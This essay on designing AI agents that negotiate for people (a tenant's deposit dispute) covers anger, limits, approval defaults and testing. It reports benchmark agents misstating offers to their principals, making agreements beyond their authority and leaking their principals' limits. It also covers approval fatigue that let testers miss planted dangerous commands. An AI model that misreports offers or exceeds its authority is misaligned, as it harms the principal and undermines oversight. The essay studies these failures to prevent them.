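Some software for separated parents shows the recipient less than this. Lara Translate's *Divorced?* describes AI that reduces an abusive message about the children to its practical question, "Will you get the kids at 3?" According to a user's review on Product Hunt, another app, BestInterest, flags hostile messages but lets the recipient view and print the originals. BestInterest's approach is better for the tenant, who may need the landlord's words in court. Australian National University's *Post-Separation Parenting App Information* notes that separated parents, including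 those who fear the other parent, often value apps for collecting evidence. The agent should show the tenant any threat of violence immediately.

The agent should also quote the sentence that contains the offer. In 27 percent of negotiations in Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, one model asked its principal to approve an amount that the counterpart had not offered. The other 16 models did so in at most 7 percent.

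### When she changes her mind

After reading the word "slob", the tenant types, "Now I won't take less than 1,000." A simulated principal likewise tightens its limit at the third turn in 30 percent of Liu's situations, which include deposit returns. Of the agreements that models reached after such a change, 13 percent met the old limit but not the new one.

Liu counted a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent reached the right outcome without exceeding its authority or revealing protected information. The models succeeded in 6 to 75 percent of negotiations, and 48 percent of their agreements involved at least one breach. A rule-based program, written with some knowledge of how the benchmark worked, succeeded in 92 percent. The models were open-weight and ran with little or no extended reasoning, so leading models may do better. The benchmark doesn't measure tone.

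Liu found that giving one model a written checklist of its duties did not raise its success rate. Code that checked each binding step prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but the model still revealed secrets in its messages. The tenant's limit should therefore be in code that can block an acceptance, as well as in the agent's instructions.

That code should also ignore tone. An app could avoid the failure of Luca and colleagues' angry buyers by giving the tone instruction only to the part that writes letters and having a separate part handle offers using only the tenant's limits.

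Threats can reveal a principal's limit. One agent in Liu's benchmark, negotiating a credit on an internet bill, threatened a formal complaint unless the company agreed to at least $145. That was its principal's limit, and the deal closed at that amount. The tenant's agent would make the same mistake by writing, "She'll sue if you offer less than 1,000." It should tie the threat to a date instead.

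A stricter limit should take effect at once, even if the principal set it in anger, because the agent can usually delay accepting an offer without losing it. Rather than reject the 950 offer, the agent can leave it unanswered for a few hours and remind her that, by her own estimate, 950 is 50 more than her court claim is worth. If she types "Fine, take 700 and be done with it", the agent should ask her to confirm, since she probably can't undo an acceptance.

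### How much control do people want?

A long dispute could require dozens of messages, and an agent might save a tenant little work if she has to approve each one. Two recent sets of results help show what she gains and loses by approving them.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the chips differently, so the right trades could benefit everyone. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that moved for them and couldn't be overruled. All three used the same model, and players could choose to move without it. When asked which they would want next time, 44 percent chose the adviser and 19 percent chose the delegate.

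Groups did better with the delegate, however. In an earlier experiment, people playing without AI captured about 54 percent of the possible gains. Access to a delegate added about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the adviser. The gain from the delegate was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive.

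Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". People often didn't ask the adviser for an offer, and when they did, they changed it 29 percent of the time, usually by making the trade smaller. They had only 60 seconds a turn, and the model used about ten of them, which left little time to consider its advice.

The game involved no free conversation or lasting relationships, so it mostly tested the ability to find good trades. The tenant's agent may well be better than she is at seeing that a two-week delay is worth 100 to the landlord, but that doesn't mean it knows better than she does which words will offend him. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's cautious trades may build trust, which the scores didn't measure.

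Too many requests for approval can also make approval meaningless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. Most of the single actions are probably harmless, but when Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session, only 13.6 percent of the testers stopped it. That share fell from about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

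Anthropic published these figures to justify having software do the checking, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A tenant may read a letter to her own landlord more carefully. Still, the results favor asking her to approve one plan that covers the tone, the limits and what she would do if the landlord refuses, rather than 30 separate messages.

Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent holds each draft for a while and then sends it unless the user objects. This would suit a message thanking the landlord for his photographs, but it is a poor fit for an accusation because the tenant may be asleep when the time runs out.

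### Choosing a default

Most people will never change an agent's settings, so its default behavior matters a great deal.

| Default | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The principal chose the words carefully and knows the counterpart | The agent sends an outburst that she meant only for the agent |
| Soften unless told otherwise | The matter is small and the principal knows about the rule | The counterpart doesn't learn that she has a serious grievance |
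| Ask first | The message contains an accusation or threat | She gets tired of the questions and approves everything |
| Decide by type of case | The agent can tell what kind of negotiation it is in | It judges the case wrongly, or she can't predict what it will do |

Deciding by type of case is probably best, provided the agent tells its principal which rule it is using. A simple way to decide is to ask the principal when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the loss from asking, which is again 5 in these invented examples.

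| Message | Chance she would want it changed | Loss if it goes out unchanged | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final offer to a stranger for a used sofa | 20% | 10 | 2 | No |
| Complaint about a broken boiler to a landlord she will keep renting from | 30% | 200 | 60 | Yes |
| First letter about the deposit | 50% | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Thanks for the landlord's photographs | 2% | 20 | 0.4 | No |

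Even if asking prevents only half of the mistakes, the boiler complaint and the first deposit letter still justify a question.

The best tone also differs from case to case. The sofa buyer might dictate, "Tell that robber 300 is my last word." She will never meet the seller again and can buy another sofa, so the agent can drop "robber", keep the final offer of 300 and record the change where she can see it. Expressing mild annoyance at the price might even help if the seller has no other buyers.

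In the boiler case, the tenant will depend on this landlord for repairs and perhaps a reference. The agent should offer her a calm draft or a delay, and explain that the landlord's resentment could hurt her more than one cold weekend would. If he has ignored three calm letters, a fourth is unlikely to work, so the agent should suggest that she say she is angry and set a date for a formal complaint.

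In the deposit dispute, the accusation may matter to the tenant as much as the money, so the agent should ask the tenant about the first letter and any new accusation or threat, and handle routine messages alone. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who similarly lets an agent run unattended on his own code but checks the reviews it writes for other teams.

A case can also change type. Talks over next year's rent become a dispute if the landlord claims that the tenant broke the oven. The tenant's agent should then tell her that it will start showing her its drafts again.

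### Leaving some of the conciliation to a third party

The tenant's agent doesn't have to repair the relationship by itself. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, after a pair reached a deal, a neutral AI interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised one. The original deal stood unless both people accepted the revision.

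Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87 percent). People who had this extra step rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, versus 4.90 for those who didn't. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added terms such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer.

The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa suggested this kind of second round in 1985. Before people agree on a price, they hide facts that the other side could exploit, such as a buyer's tight deadline. Once the price is fixed, both sides can use those facts to find better terms.

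In the deposit case, the tenant's agent could press for the money and settle at 975. A neutral AI could then learn from the tenant that she needs a reference, and from the landlord that he is worried about a bad review. It might propose that he pay today, withdraw the carpet accusation in writing and provide an honest reference, while she agrees not to post about the dispute. Her own agent would not have to tell the landlord that she needs anything from him.

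The experiment used a friendly sale with modest stakes and did not test the effects of anger. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from an interviewer's attention, since the other pairs were not interviewed. The landlord also holds the tenant's money after they settle, so what the tenant reveals could hurt her until he pays. A second round requires a first agreement, which an insulting opening letter makes less likely.

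### How to test an agent's handling of anger

A good test would randomly assign people in real disputes, or at least realistic ones with money at stake, to agents that relay anger, soften it, name it or ask first. It would need about 290 disputes for each of the four kinds of agent, or nearly 1,200 in total, to reliably detect a fall in the settlement rate from 80 to 70 percent.

Researchers would first have principals rate their own anger as they give the instruction, and have recipients rate the anger in the agent's message. The average difference between the two ratings could mislead on its own. If one tenant's anger is 3 out of 10 and another's is 9, an agent that makes both sound like a 6 misrepresents each by 3 points, but its average error is zero.

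The test should also check whether the agent kept the amount, the deadline and any conditions unchanged, and whether it revealed the principal's limit. Software can do much of this checking from the message logs, as in Liu's benchmark. It would have to use the principal's latest instructions, including any changed during the negotiation.

To measure the outcome, researchers should count the money the principal actually receives and include failed negotiations, valued at what the principal gets from the fallback. Otherwise, an agent that wins large concessions in a few cases and fails to reach a deal in the rest could look best.

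To measure regret, researchers could show principals their original instruction beside the message the agent sent, first after a day and again after a month, and ask which they would now send. Some principals should answer before they know how the dispute ended, because tenants whose landlord paid will probably approve of whatever the agent wrote.

Finally, researchers should ask what each side understood. They could ask the landlord how angry the tenant is, what she is angry about, and whether she would go to court, then compare his answers with hers. They should also ask the tenant what she thinks he read. Asking about general satisfaction is a poor substitute. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. Both models represented 28 of the participants, in different versions of the market, and 11 of those participants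 preferred the weaker model's results.

Researchers could use the same test to check for unequal treatment by giving the agent the same instructions under men's and women's names, or in different dialects, and comparing how much anger it leaves in each letter.
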